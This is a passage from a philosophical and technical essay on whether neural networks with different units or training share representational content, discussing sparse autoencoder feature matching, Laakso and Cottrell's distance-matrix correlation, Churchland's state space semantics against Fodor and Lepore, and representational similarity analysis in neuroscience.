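A has a correlation of 0.95 with B and −0.32 with C, so we match A with B. The calculation doesn't involve the number of units in either network or require anyone to know what A stands for. It also ignores scale, so it doesn't matter that B is generally more active than A. Zeros also count as evidence. *SharedSAE* (2026) keeps the inputs on which a feature is active in only one of the two models, because dropping them would hide real disagreements.

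The same formula works for single units. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) applied it to five copies of a small language model that differed only in their random starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through all five and looked for each unit's best match in every other copy. The best of many thousands of candidates will correlate somewhat by chance, so they repeated the search with the other copy's layers randomly rotated and subtracted the correlation they found. Only 1,253 of 98,304 units, about 1.3 per cent, kept an average correlation above 0.5. In a smaller version of the model, 4.16 per cent did.

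The few units that passed usually had a clear interpretation. One was active when the previous token contained a comma, and another responded to medical text. They also seem to matter for the models' predictions. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that silencing all the other units barely changed them. Still, nearly all the units failed to match, even though the models had the same design and training data, which are about the best conditions for finding matches. This is strong evidence against using single units as common axes.

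In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) matched features instead of units. They compared, among other models, Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, and Gemma-2-9B, which has 3,584. They paired each feature with its most correlated counterpart in the other model. They then discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose most activating words had nothing in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. Finally, they compared how the directions of the remaining features were arranged within each model.

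For one pair of middle layers, the arrangements scored 0.70 on a measure that allows for rotating and stretching one to fit the other, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. On a measure that compares the distances between features, the same layers scored only 0.195, though random pairings scored close to zero. Lan and colleagues also compared Gemma-2-2B with its predecessor, Gemma-1-2B, and found that features for emotions were arranged similarly in both, but features for countries were not clearly more similar than expected by chance.

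In most of these comparisons, only 10 to 30 per cent of the pairs survived the filtering, so the high scores apply only to a selected part of each dictionary. Lan and colleagues conclude that the models share many features but that a notable fraction is specific to each autoencoder. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found a similarly mixed result in a study of 162 models. The score for how far a trained model's dimensions recur in the others averaged 0.196, while dimensions taken directly from the pixels scored 0.031, hardly better than noise.

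### Do the same features come back?

If a feature has no match in another network, the networks may really differ, or the autoencoders may have arbitrarily picked out different sets of features. Researchers can check for the second possibility by training several autoencoders on a single network, where any disagreement must come from the method.

In recent work, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn a text into a single vector. In each model, about 70 per cent of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in every larger one. Two directions counted as a match if the cosine of the angle between them was at least 0.7, which means they were at most about 46 degrees apart. Such a match is unlikely to arise by chance, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees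 apart. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59 per cent of the features matched. For principal component analysis, an older method that picks the directions along which the data vary most, the figure was usually near zero and never above 15 per cent.

Even features that recur can change with dictionary size. Peng and colleagues found a feature in a small dictionary that responded both to mathematical transforms and to questions about the Transformers films. The largest dictionary had separate features for these. A general feature can also disappear as the dictionary grows and return when it grows further, as one for words beginning with "a" did. This effect went away when the smaller dictionaries could use as many features per input as the largest ones.

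In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) instead varied the amount of training data, comparing dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million activation vectors. A dictionary trained on 5 million vectors reconstructed the model's activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2 per cent of its features closely matched the reference's. With 50 million vectors, 29 per cent did. An accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own axes. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features will converge as the data grow, but only if there is a single best dictionary.

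The random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights, also affects which features it learns. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. About 52 per cent of the features were stable, appearing in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, appearing in no more than 5 per cent. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones. With more training, the share of unstable features fell to about 8 per cent and levelled off.

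Together, the unstable features filled much the same region of activation space in every run, though their individual directions differed, so they weren't just noise. Similarly, two people could describe positions on the same tabletop with different pairs of axes, and neither pair would be the right one. To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features and confined 20 of them to a two-dimensional plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

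An older paper, Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), reports the best-known negative result. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent of their features. For dictionaries of about 33,000 features on a much smaller model, the figure was 42 per cent. Across nine runs on the smaller model, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is best seen as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space and not as a list of the features that the model truly uses.

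These percentages come from different models, layers and dictionary sizes, and dictionary size probably explains some of the gap. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less. According to Peng and colleagues' theory, a dictionary recovers the most common features first, so a larger one would add rarer features, which may be harder to learn consistently. The share of recurring features could then fall while their number rises. For example, 30 per cent of 131,000 is about 39,000 features. The type of autoencoder also matters. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, an older type that penalises activity without fixing *k* had almost no unstable features, but it rebuilt the activation vectors less accurately.

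So a network's common, influential features seem to be reasonably stable, while many rarer ones depend on choices that have nothing to do with the network. This is a problem for Churchland, but not a hopeless one, because two networks could still have the same content with respect to their stable features, with no definite answer for the rest.

### What a label is evidence of

Fodor and Lepore said that we can't tell whether two spaces have the same axes until we know what the axes mean. Correlation lets us match features without knowing what they mean, because it compares the inputs that activate them. But it can't distinguish properties that always occur together. In the fruit example, A and B might both stand for red, or one of them might instead stand for fruit that people eat with the skin on. More inputs would rule out some of these alternatives. Even then, the match would depend on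 what activates the features, so Fodor and Lepore could ask again why content needs a space at all.

A convincing label is not enough to show that a feature is a stable part of the network. One feature in Paulo and Belrose's study responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but the nearest feature in another run responded to groups of letters inside longer, often foreign, words. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Machine-written descriptions of the autoencoders' features could still score highly, although few of the features reappeared from one run to the next.

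Changing a feature and watching what the network does is better evidence, because it tests how the network uses the feature as well as what activates it. The flattery direction that Jiralerspong and Bricken transferred from Llama to Qwen passed such a test. The same test would be useful for the few thousand features in Claude 3 Sonnet whose directions didn't line up with the base model's, since those features may have the same causes in both models but different effects.

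A dictionary with a direction for every concept also resembles the theory that Fodor and Lepore dismissed as disquotational, in which all concepts are equally far apart. Learned directions avoid this because they are not all at right angles to each other. Lan and colleagues mention that in a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, features for particular diseases lie close together within a larger cluster for disease. The similarity of two diseases then depends on the distance between their features rather than on any single axis.

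## Reading content from distances between points

The relative account needs no common axes, because it uses only the distances between points within each space. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell turned this idea into a measurement. They agreed with Fodor and Lepore that state space semantics is holistic, but held that it is possible to find out whether two spaces have the same relations. On their criterion, points in two spaces represent the same thing if and only if they stand in the same distance relations to the other points in their own spaces.

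Researchers could already study such relations with cluster analysis, which joins the closest points first, then the closest groups, and draws the result as a tree. NETtalk's designers used it to find the division between vowels and consonants. Researchers can compare the trees for two networks by eye, but Laakso and Cottrell knew of no rigorous way to say how alike two trees are, and they wanted a numerical measure.

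### Comparing two lists of distances

First, one runs the same *m* inputs through both networks and records the activation vectors, **x**<sub>1</sub> to **x**<sub>m</sub> in network X and **y**<sub>1</sub> to **y**<sub>m</sub> in network Y. These are matched inputs, so **x**<sub>i</sub> and **y**<sub>i</sub> are responses to the same thing. Next, one computes the distance between every pair of points within each network:

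$$d^X_{ij} = \lVert\mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{x}_j\rVert, \qquad d^Y_{ij} = \lVert\mathbf{y}_i - \mathbf{y}_j\rVert$$

Each of the *m* points has *m* − 1 partners, so counting every pair once gives *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances. Three inputs give three distances, and 627 inputs give 196,251. The two lists have the same length even if the networks have different numbers of units, because the length depends only on the number of inputs.

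The last step is to correlate the two lists:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{i<j}(d^X_{ij} - \bar d^X)(d^Y_{ij} - \bar d^Y)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}(d^X_{ij} - \bar d^X)^2\;\sum_{i<j}(d^Y_{ij} - \bar d^Y)^2}}$$

where the bars mark the average distance in each network. This is the same correlation that researchers use to match learned features, but it runs over pairs of inputs instead of single inputs. The result is the distance-matrix correlation.

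Three small networks show how it behaves:

| Network | Red | Orange | Blue | Red–orange | Red–blue | Orange–blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 4) | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| B | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 6) | (9, 1, 6) | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| C | (0, 0) | (3, 4) | (3, 0) | 5 | 3 | 4 |

A has two units and B has three, but every distance in B is twice the corresponding distance in A, so the correlation between the two sets of distances is 1.

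Network C is network A with orange and blue exchanged. The average distance is 4 in both. The red–orange distance is 1 below the average in A and 1 above it in C, the red–blue distance is the reverse, and the orange–blue distance equals the average in both. The correlation is therefore

$$r = \frac{(-1)(1) + (1)(-1) + (0)(0)}{\sqrt{2 \times 2}} = -1$$

A and C use the same three positions and so form identical triangles. They differ only in which input produces which point, and the method can tell them apart only because we know which inputs match.

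### Why position, orientation and size drop out

Suppose we shift a whole space by adding the same vector **c** to every point. The shift cancels when we subtract one point from another, since (**x**<sub>i</sub> + **c**) − (**x**<sub>j</sub> + **c**) = **x**<sub>i</sub> − **x**<sub>j</sub>. To rotate or reflect the space, we multiply every point by a matrix *Q* for which *Q*<sup>T</sup>*Q* is the identity matrix, the one that leaves every vector as it was. This doesn't affect the distances either:

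$$\lVert Q\mathbf{x}_i - Q\mathbf{x}_j\rVert^2 = (\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}_j)^T Q^T Q\,(\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}_j) = \lVert\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}_j\rVert^2$$

Exchanging two units reflects activation space, so distances between points stay the same. The card network and its swapped twin looked very different when we compared their coordinates, but red and green are 0.99 apart in both.

Enlarging the whole space multiplies every distance, and the average distance, by the same number. That number appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula for *r*, so it cancels. B can therefore be twice the size of A and still match it perfectly.

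The correlation also stays the same if we add a fixed amount to every distance, and that does change the shape. Distances of 103, 105 and 104 correlate perfectly with A's 3, 5 and 4, although A's triangle has a right angle and the triangle with the longer sides is almost equilateral. So a correlation of 1 is slightly weaker than the criterion it is supposed to measure, because two networks can reach it without having the same distance relations, even after we allow for differences in size.

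### Colour networks with different senses

Laakso and Cottrell tried the method on networks that sort colours. They treated networks with different input codes as different "species", whose senses register the same light differently. They asked whether networks that give colours the same names also represent them similarly in their hidden layers.

Their data were instrument readings of 627 red, yellow, green, blue or purple colour samples. Each reading gave the intensity at one wavelength of visible light. For the first experiment they kept 12 readings per sample and encoded them in three ways. The "real" encoding used 12 inputs, each between 0 and 1. The "binary" encoding wrote each reading as eight binary digits, which took 96 inputs. The "gaussian" encoding spread each reading over five inputs as a bump of activity centred on the reading's value.

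The "sequential" encoding did not describe the light. Laakso and Cottrell numbered the samples from 001 to 627 and gave the network the three digits. The samples were in order of colour, with 115 reds followed by 120 yellows and so on, so a sample's number carried some information about its colour. But distances between the inputs were a poor guide to colour, because changing any digit by one moved the point equally far. Sample 245, for example, was as close to sample 345 as to sample 244.

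For each encoding, they trained five networks from different random weights for up to 10,000 passes through the data. Each network had three hidden units and five outputs, one for each colour name. They then computed the distances between points in each network's hidden layer and correlated these distances for every pair of networks.

Networks with the same encoding always correlated above 0.87. Correlations between networks with real, binary and gaussian encodings were all above 0.8, and those between these networks and the sequential ones were somewhat lower.

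This agreement is more impressive the more the networks' input encodings differed. Laakso and Cottrell applied the method to the inputs themselves and found that the real and gaussian encodings correlated at nearly 1, although they had expected the encodings to be fairly different. Those two encodings had almost the same similarity structure, so it would have been odd if the networks trained on them had disagreed. The binary networks are better evidence, because the binary inputs correlated only about 0.6 with the other two. The sequential inputs were almost uncorrelated with the rest, so whatever agreement the sequential networks reached had to come from learning the same colour names.

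### Different numbers of hidden units

The second experiment varied the size of the hidden layer from one unit to ten. It used only the real encoding, now with all 61 original readings, and a variation on the sequential one. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among the rest, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.934 for both encodings.

For each encoding, Laakso and Cottrell also trained ten more networks with five hidden units, changing only the starting weights. These correlated at 0.929 for the real encoding and 0.944 for the sequential one, so going from three hidden units to ten made about as little difference as changing the starting weights.

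Training rearranged the samples in the hidden layers, and within an encoding it did so in nearly the same way each time. Across the different sizes, the correlation between a network's hidden layer and its own input patterns averaged only 0.232 for the real encoding and 0.333 for the sequential one. Townsend later recreated both sets of experiments and got similar results, with small variations from the randomness of training.

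In the second experiment, however, the correlation between the real and the sequential networks was only about 0.3, lower than in the first. Laakso and Cottrell think the most likely reason is that the networks were trained less. Training in the second experiment could stop after 500 passes if errors on held-out samples had not fallen for 50 passes, whereas the first experiment allowed many more passes without improvement.

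The explanation is plausible, but only longer runs of the same networks could confirm it. Networks with the same encoding still agreed at about 0.93 after the shorter training, so it can't have left their hidden layers in a random state. They had settled into one arrangement for the real encoding and a rather different one for the sequential encoding, even though the task was to give the same samples the same five names. So a shared task does not guarantee shared distances, at least until training has gone on for long enough. This is compatible with Laakso and Cottrell's conclusion that individuals with different "sensory organs" may represent the world in similar ways, provided that "may" is read as claiming only a possibility.

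### How much of the score comes from sorting?

Two networks can also show a high correlation simply because each responds alike to samples of the same colour, even if they arrange the colours differently. Suppose networks A and C each receive two reds, two oranges and two blues, and respond identically to both samples of a colour. Of the 15 pairs of samples, three match in colour, so their distance is 0 in both networks. The other 12 pairs repeat each of the old distances four times. The correlation between A and C rises from −1 to 0.66, although C still has orange and blue the wrong way round. With more samples of each colour, the correlation approaches 0.78.

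Most of that score comes from both networks putting samples of the same colour close together, which any network that has learned to sort colours is likely to do. In Laakso and Cottrell's experiments, roughly a fifth of all pairs had the same colour. Their correlations above 0.9 are too high to come from sorting alone, unless the five colours were almost equally far apart in every network. But a single correlation over all 196,251 pairs doesn't show how much of the agreement is about sorting and how much is about, say, whether purple is closer to blue than to green.

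Townsend separated the two by training networks to recognise people in photographs. One collection had eight pictures each of ten people with different expressions, and the other, from Yale, had eleven pictures each of fifteen people. Townsend computed the distance-matrix correlation in Laakso and Cottrell's way and then computed it again for the prototype points alone, with one average point for each person. A further version used only distances between pictures of the same person. These are the averages over all pairs of networks:

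| Networks | All pictures | One prototype per person | Pictures of the same person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressions, 80 hidden units | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Yale, 80 hidden units | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Expressions, 5 to 25 hidden units | 0.83 | 0.07 | below 0.1 |
| Yale, 5 to 25 hidden units | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

The smaller networks still recognised people accurately, and their overall scores look respectable. But which people lay close together differed almost completely from one small network to the next. Anyone who relied on the overall score would have wrongly concluded that these networks represented the similarities between people in the same way.

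This matters for Churchland, who put most weight on the distances between prototypes. Churchland expected that including every point would only make the comparison more fine-grained, but Townsend's small networks show that it can hide a disagreement between the prototypes. Computing a separate score for the prototypes easily solves this problem. Colour seems a more favourable case than faces, since Townsend's colour networks arranged their categories consistently, in ways that match how people judge colours.

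### From distances to ranks

According to Shea, Laakso and Cottrell's longer journal version, *Content and cluster analysis* (2000), changed the measure from the distances themselves to their order. For each network, one lists the pairs of inputs from the closest to the furthest apart, then measures how well the two lists agree. The score is +1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is exactly reversed.

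Shea calls this statistic "Guzman Point Alienation", and Fonseca, in *De uma semântica conceptual para uma neurosemântica*, calls it "Gutnam point alienation". Both are almost certainly misspellings of Guttman's point alienation, named after Louis Guttman, who developed methods for analysing rank orders. Townsend, however, describes the 2000 paper as using the ordinary correlation, like its predecessor.

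The choice matters when two networks agree on which pairs are closer but not on how much closer. A network with distances of 1, 10 and 9.5 puts the pairs in the same order as network A, so its rank correlation with A is 1, but its ordinary correlation is 0.89. Ranks are safer if we have no reason to think that distances in one network are proportional to distances in another. They don't solve the sorting problem, however, because pairs of the same colour would still come first in both lists.

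### Churchland's revision of 1998

Churchland saw this work before it was published in a journal and called it a "decisive answer" to Fodor and Lepore, who replied in 1999 that similar neural spaces need not have similar contents. By then Churchland had abandoned shared axes. In his new account, as Shea quotes it, a point's content depends on its position relative to all the other points that have content, and on its causal relations to "stable and objective macrofeatures of the external environment", which for colour would include red things and blue things.

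Fonseca calls this dual aspect semantics and describes it as combining a causal theory with conceptual role semantics, the view that a representation gets its content from its role among other representations. Philosophers usually explain this role in terms of inferences, but Churchland's version replaces it with a set of distances.

In Churchland's illustration, two networks learn to sort photographs of faces into four families, the Hatfields, Andersons, Wilsons and McCoys. They end up with different weights, perhaps because they saw the photographs in different orders. Each network develops a prototype point for every family, but the points are in different places in the two activation spaces. If we join the four prototypes in each space with straight lines, we get a solid with four corners and six edges. One solid is rotated and shifted relative to the other, but both have the same shape.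 In both, for example, the Hatfield prototype is closer to the Anderson prototype than to the McCoy prototype.

With more categories and more units the solid becomes a "hypersolid", which nobody can draw but which still has edges of definite length. Churchland proposed a formula for comparing two of them, which Townsend sets out:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \text{average}\left[\frac{|AB - A'B'|}{AB + A'B'}\right]$$

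*AB* is the length of an edge in the first network, *A′B′* is the length of the corresponding edge in the second, and the average covers all the edges. If every edge has the same length in both networks, the similarity is 1.

The three colour networks show a weakness in the formula. A and B score 0.67, because each edge in B is twice as long and contributes ⅓ to the average. A and C score 0.83. The formula therefore rates A as more similar to the network with orange and blue exchanged than to the one with the same arrangement at twice the size. Shrinking B to A's size first would raise its score to 1, and Churchland did intend the solids to be aligned before the comparison. But C would still score 0.83, even though the correlation between its arrangement and A's is −1. Townsend compared the two measures on further examples, found that they can contradict each other, and preferred Laakso and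 Cottrell's. Churchland also relied on theirs for actual networks.

Churchland thought that one could usually match two solids without a common reference point, because they would fit together in only one way. A and C, whose triangles have sides of 3, 4 and 5, do fit together in only one way, but that fit pairs A's orange with C's blue. If relative position alone determined content, C's response to blue things would mean orange. The causal half of Churchland's account is meant to prevent this, since blue things produce that response.

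Laakso and Cottrell do not have to work out which points to compare, because they pair points produced by the same sample. Their score therefore already combines the two halves of Churchland's account, using causes to pair the points and distances to measure how similar they are.

For Shea, distances show only which activation vectors count as instances of the same representation, since nearby points form a cluster. The cluster gets its content from the samples that belong to it, and its distance from other clusters is not part of that content. If two people agree about which things are orange but disagree about whether orange is more like red or more like blue, Churchland's account implies that they have somewhat different concepts of orange. Shea's account implies that they have the same concept but place it differently relative to their other color concepts.

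The two accounts also disagree about networks A and C. Shea would say that both represent red, orange and blue, despite the correlation of −1. For Shea, a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's test is good evidence that two trained networks have the same contents, provided they learned from the same samples and give the same answers. A low score doesn't settle whether the contents differ, because the same clusters may be in different places. Networks that share some contents but not others could also get a low score, and we couldn't tell which from the single number.

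### The same method in neuroscience

Neuroscientists developed nearly the same method to test computer models of vision against brains. Such a test seemed to require knowing which unit of the model corresponds to which recorded neuron or voxel, the smallest block of tissue a brain scanner can measure. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). As with Laakso and Cottrell's colour samples, researchers show the same stimuli to the brain and the model, make a table for each of the distances between its responses, and compare the tables. Neuroscientists call such a table a representational dissimilarity matrix.

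Kriegeskorte (2009), in *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models*, compares the responses of individual neurons to fingerprints and brain regions to fingers. The responses are probably unique to each subject, but corresponding regions should do the same job in different subjects. The matrix is meant to capture what the regions have in common. Its entries can be measures other than ordinary distance, and Kriegeskorte suggests 1 minus the correlation between two activity patterns. This measure is 0 for patterns that rise and fall together, 1 for unrelated patterns and 2 for opposite ones.

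The method came mainly from psychology and owed little to the philosophical dispute. In 1970, Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman were already comparing similarities among things with similarities among people's representations of them. The two lines of work were not entirely separate, though, since Kriegeskorte's review lists Laakso and Cottrell's 2000 paper among the related approaches.

Neuroscientists also added ways to check whether a correlation between two matrices could be due to chance. The usual tests don't apply because each stimulus contributes to many entries, so the entries aren't independent. Instead, one can shuffle the stimulus labels in one matrix many times and count how often the correlation is at least as high as the real one. With only red, orange and blue, there are six ways to assign the labels, and one of them makes A and B match perfectly, so even a correlation of 1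 would come up by chance one time in six. Studies therefore need many more than three stimuli.

With these matrices, researchers can compare almost anything that responds to the same stimuli. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, where Kriegeskorte worked, describes the matrix as a hub that connects different people, species, brain regions and models. Researchers can also include behaviour by filling a matrix with people's judgements of dissimilarity or with how often they confuse two stimuli. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) provided software for such comparisons, and the method is still in regular use. *Network-Resolved and Frequency-Specific EEG–fMRI Representational Similarity Analysis of Visual Imagery* lists as its fundamental assumption that stimuli with similar content should produce similar response patterns. The analysis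 therefore takes for granted something close to what Churchland was trying to establish.

The best-known application compared people with monkeys. According to *Representational maps in the brain*, both saw pictures of a wide range of animate and inanimate things while researchers measured activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. The researchers scanned the people but recorded from single neurons in the monkeys, so the two sets of measurements could not be paired. The two matrices nevertheless correlated, and both showed the same main categories. Several computer models of vision from that time did not reproduce the pattern well.

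The individual entries also showed where the species differed. In Kriegeskorte's summary, human faces were further apart in the human brain region, and monkey and ape faces were further apart in the monkey region.

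## Networks with different dimensions and different histories

Laakso and Cottrell's measure works for networks with different numbers of units, so Churchland took their results to show that people with different brains can share concepts. Fodor and Lepore replied in 1999 that he had answered the wrong question. They had asked how people with different beliefs can mean similar things. In their view, the measure shows at most how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states, which has "nothing in particular to do with meaning".

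### Nebraska and Guadalajara

Fodor and Lepore's argument begins with semantic spaces in which each axis represents a property. Suppose Ana and Ben have the same concept of Nebraska, except that Ana thinks it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and Ben has never heard of Guadalajara. Ana's space then has an axis for closeness to Guadalajara, and Ben's doesn't. How similar are their concepts of Nebraska?

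Suppose Ana's concept of Nebraska is at (0.9, 0.7, 0.4), for flatness, ruralness and closeness to Guadalajara, and Ben's is at (0.9, 0.7), for flatness and ruralness. We can't calculate the distance between them because Ben's has no third coordinate to subtract from Ana's 0.4. If we ignore the third axis, the two concepts are identical. If we set Ben's missing coordinate to 0, they are 0.4 apart, but this attributes to Ben a belief about a city he has never heard of. Fodor and Lepore conclude that similarity between spaces with different semantic dimensions is undefined.

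Fodor and Lepore see this as an old problem in new notation. Anyone who thinks meaning depends on belief has to say which beliefs two people must share to mean the same thing. The traditional answer relies on the distinction between analytic truths, which hold by virtue of meaning alone, and synthetic truths, which also depend on how the world is. On this view, Ana and Ben would need to agree that Nebraska is a place, but not on how far it is from Guadalajara. They don't believe anyone can draw this distinction, and Churchland rejects it too. So Churchland needs another way to decide which axes matter, and Fodor and Lepore say the geometry doesn't supply one.

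### Neurons are not semantic dimensions

Churchland praised Laakso and Cottrell's measure because it works across networks that differ in their connections, sensory inputs and "neural dimensionality". Fodor and Lepore had expected that list to include semantic dimensions, which were the subject of their challenge. They think Churchland shifts from semantic spaces, whose coordinates represent what a person believes about things, to neural ones. Churchland's 1995 book, which contains the face space, labels the axes of one cube with facial features and those of another with the names of neurons.

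Fodor and Lepore say that even if we had a perfect method for finding matching states in brains of different sizes, we would still need an argument that matching states have matching contents. They say physicalism, the view that mental states are physical, doesn't provide one. One version of physicalism identifies each individual mental state with an individual brain state. On another version, brain states of the same kind have the same content. Neither version covers two states that merely occupy corresponding places in spaces of different sizes.

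I think they are right that Churchland needs to give an argument here. But they describe the measure as if it compared two brains in isolation. Laakso and Cottrell pair the points by the input that produced them, so a high score also means that the paired states respond to the same things in the world, though that may not be enough for shared content.

### Putting a small space inside a larger one

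Churchland also argued geometrically that different numbers of dimensions don't matter. If two spaces contain solids of the same shape, the solids lie in flat regions with the same number of dimensions, where we can compare them. A triangle lies in a plane whether it is drawn on paper or made of string stretched across a room. Fodor and Lepore take this to mean that the smaller space fits inside the larger one, so that every state in the smaller space has a counterpart in the larger. They argue that the counterpart can have a different content.

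In Fodor and Lepore's example, one person's semantic space has only three axes, which run from hard to soft, black to white and heavy to light. A second person has the same axes plus one for animacy, and believes that rocks are much more animate than turtles. Both place rocks at the same point on the three shared axes. Fodor and Lepore don't think this makes the two people's concepts of a rock similar. For readers who still aren't sure, they add an axis for abstractness and suppose that the second person thinks rocks are at least as abstract as the natural numbers.

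A less fanciful case is Homer's concept of water. Homer knew that water is wet, that people can drink it and that it freezes in winter. Our concept includes all this but also belongs to a chemical theory that Homer did not know. Fodor and Lepore call the conditions for having the same content "non-monotonic", meaning that two concepts can match on everything considered so far and stop matching when we consider more.

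They make the same point about brain states. A group of neurons might have a pattern of activity whose function is to make an animal flee. If those neurons were part of a larger brain and kept all their connections to one another, the same pattern could still occur. But it might not make the larger animal flee, or have any function at all, because its effects depend on which other neurons the group connects to. So a position in the smaller space need not be the same kind of brain state in the larger one, let alone have the same content.

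These examples are a problem for the view that a state keeps its content whenever it keeps its coordinates on the old axes. They are less clearly a problem for Churchland's proposal, which required the two solids to have the same shape, because a new axis can change the shape.

### Adding a unit to network A

When a network gains a unit, the formula for the distance between two points gains one term. If *d* is the old distance and *δ* is the difference between the two points on the new unit, the new distance *d′* is given by

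$$d'^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-y_i)^2 + (x_{n+1}-y_{n+1})^2 = d^2 + \delta^2$$

Distances can therefore stay the same or grow, but they can't shrink. In network A, whose responses to red, orange and blue form a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5, suppose we add a third unit. If it has the same activation for all three colours, every *δ* is 0 and the correlation with the original network is 1. It doesn't matter whether the shared activation is 0 or 500. The table shows what happens if the third unit stays at 0 for red and blue but responds to orange:

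| Third unit's response to orange | Red–orange | Red–blue | Orange–blue | Correlation with original A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 5 | 4.12 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5.66 | 0 |
| 12 | 12.37 | 5 | 12.65 | −0.85 |

Since the original distances differ from their average by −1, 1 and 0, the numerator of the correlation is the new red–blue distance minus the new red–orange distance, or 5 − √(9 + *δ*²). It is positive when the response is below 4, zero at 4 and negative above 4.

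If the third unit stands for animacy, this is the rock example. When someone thinks rocks are extremely animate, their rock point lies far from their other points, which changes its distance to turtles, bricks and everything else whose animacy is different. The two people's rock concepts then have the same coordinates on the shared axes but different relative positions. The relative account therefore implies that the concepts differ, as Fodor and Lepore hold, so the example doesn't refute it.

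This only works if the inputs reveal the difference. If we test the two people with granite, chalk and pumice, and the second person thinks that all rocks are equally animate, every *δ* is 0 and the correlation is 1. We would have to include something whose animacy differs from a rock's, such as a turtle. We know what to include here because Fodor and Lepore have told us what the second person believes, but an investigator comparing two real networks usually wouldn't know.

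A test with many inputs can also miss a single misplaced concept. Each of *m* inputs appears in *m* − 1 of the *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances, a share of 2/*m*. With Laakso and Cottrell's 627 colour samples, one misplaced point affects 626 of 196,251 distances, about 0.3 per cent. Unless the point has moved a very long way, the overall correlation will hardly change. A better test of whether two people share the concept of a rock would correlate only the distances from the rock to everything else.

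Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues give a related warning about representational similarity analysis, the neuroscientists' version of the method. Two systems may work differently even if the distances between their responses to one set of pictures are similar. Studies comparing artificial networks with primate vision have reached contradictory results, and Dujmović and colleagues show how wrong inferences about mechanism could produce such contradictions when complex systems respond to complex stimuli.

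The example of the fleeing animal is harder to answer. The original neurons can have exactly the same activations in the larger brain, and so the same distances, but those activations can have completely different effects. Comparing distances within the group can't reveal this, just as it couldn't reveal a change to the card network's outgoing weights.

A refinement that Shea suggests for another purpose might help. Some distances in a layer strongly affect how the next layer responds, while others barely do, and Shea proposes taking this into account when deciding which points belong together. Shea says the idea still needs testing. If we measured distances entirely by their effects on the next layer, the neurons in the larger brain would no longer match the originals. In the extreme case where they connect to nothing outside the group, all the distances between their patterns would be zero.

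### Clusters instead of units

Shea's main reply to Fodor and Lepore is that semantic dimensions are clusters of points, not individual hidden units. The number of units then doesn't matter much, because a layer with three units and a layer with ten can both sort colour samples into the same five clusters. Shea reads their objection as assuming that each hidden unit stands for a property, so a layer with more units must represent more properties. On that assumption, a state that meant "wet and drinkable" would have to mean something like "wet, drinkable and H₂O" once the layer gained a unit.

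If adding the vectors of two clusters gives the vector of a third, Shea counts only the first two as basic, and the third doesn't need its own dimension. Principal component analysis can help identify the basic clusters. But many other sets of directions would describe the same points equally well, so Shea wants most of the chosen directions to point to clusters the network actually has.

This explains how two networks can have different numbers of units but the same semantic dimensions. It is a little unfair to Fodor and Lepore, though, who had insisted that neurons and semantic dimensions are different and accused Churchland of confusing them. Their problem also recurs when two networks have different clusters. For example, Ana's network might have a cluster for Guadalajara that Ben's lacks.

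Shea can say that their Nebraska clusters still have the same content, because on Shea's account a cluster's relations to other clusters are not part of its content. Churchland can't adopt this answer without giving up holism. If the meaning of "Nebraska" depends on its distances to all the other points, Ana's "Nebraska" has one more distance than Ben's, and we still need to know how much the difference matters.

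### Comparing neighbours

Another reply comes from the study of language models. In *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024) defend a holistic theory of word meaning against Fodor and Lepore. Distributional semantics represents a word's meaning by the words that appear near it in a large collection of texts. The simplest version counts how often each word appears near every other word. In their toy example, "dog" appears 50 times near "paws", 77 times near "bark" and 3 times near "wing". The counts for "cat" are 48, 4 and 2, and those for "bird" are 0, 10 and 47. The cosine of the angle between the count vectors for "dog" and "cat" is 0.61, while for "cat" and "bird" it is only 0.06.

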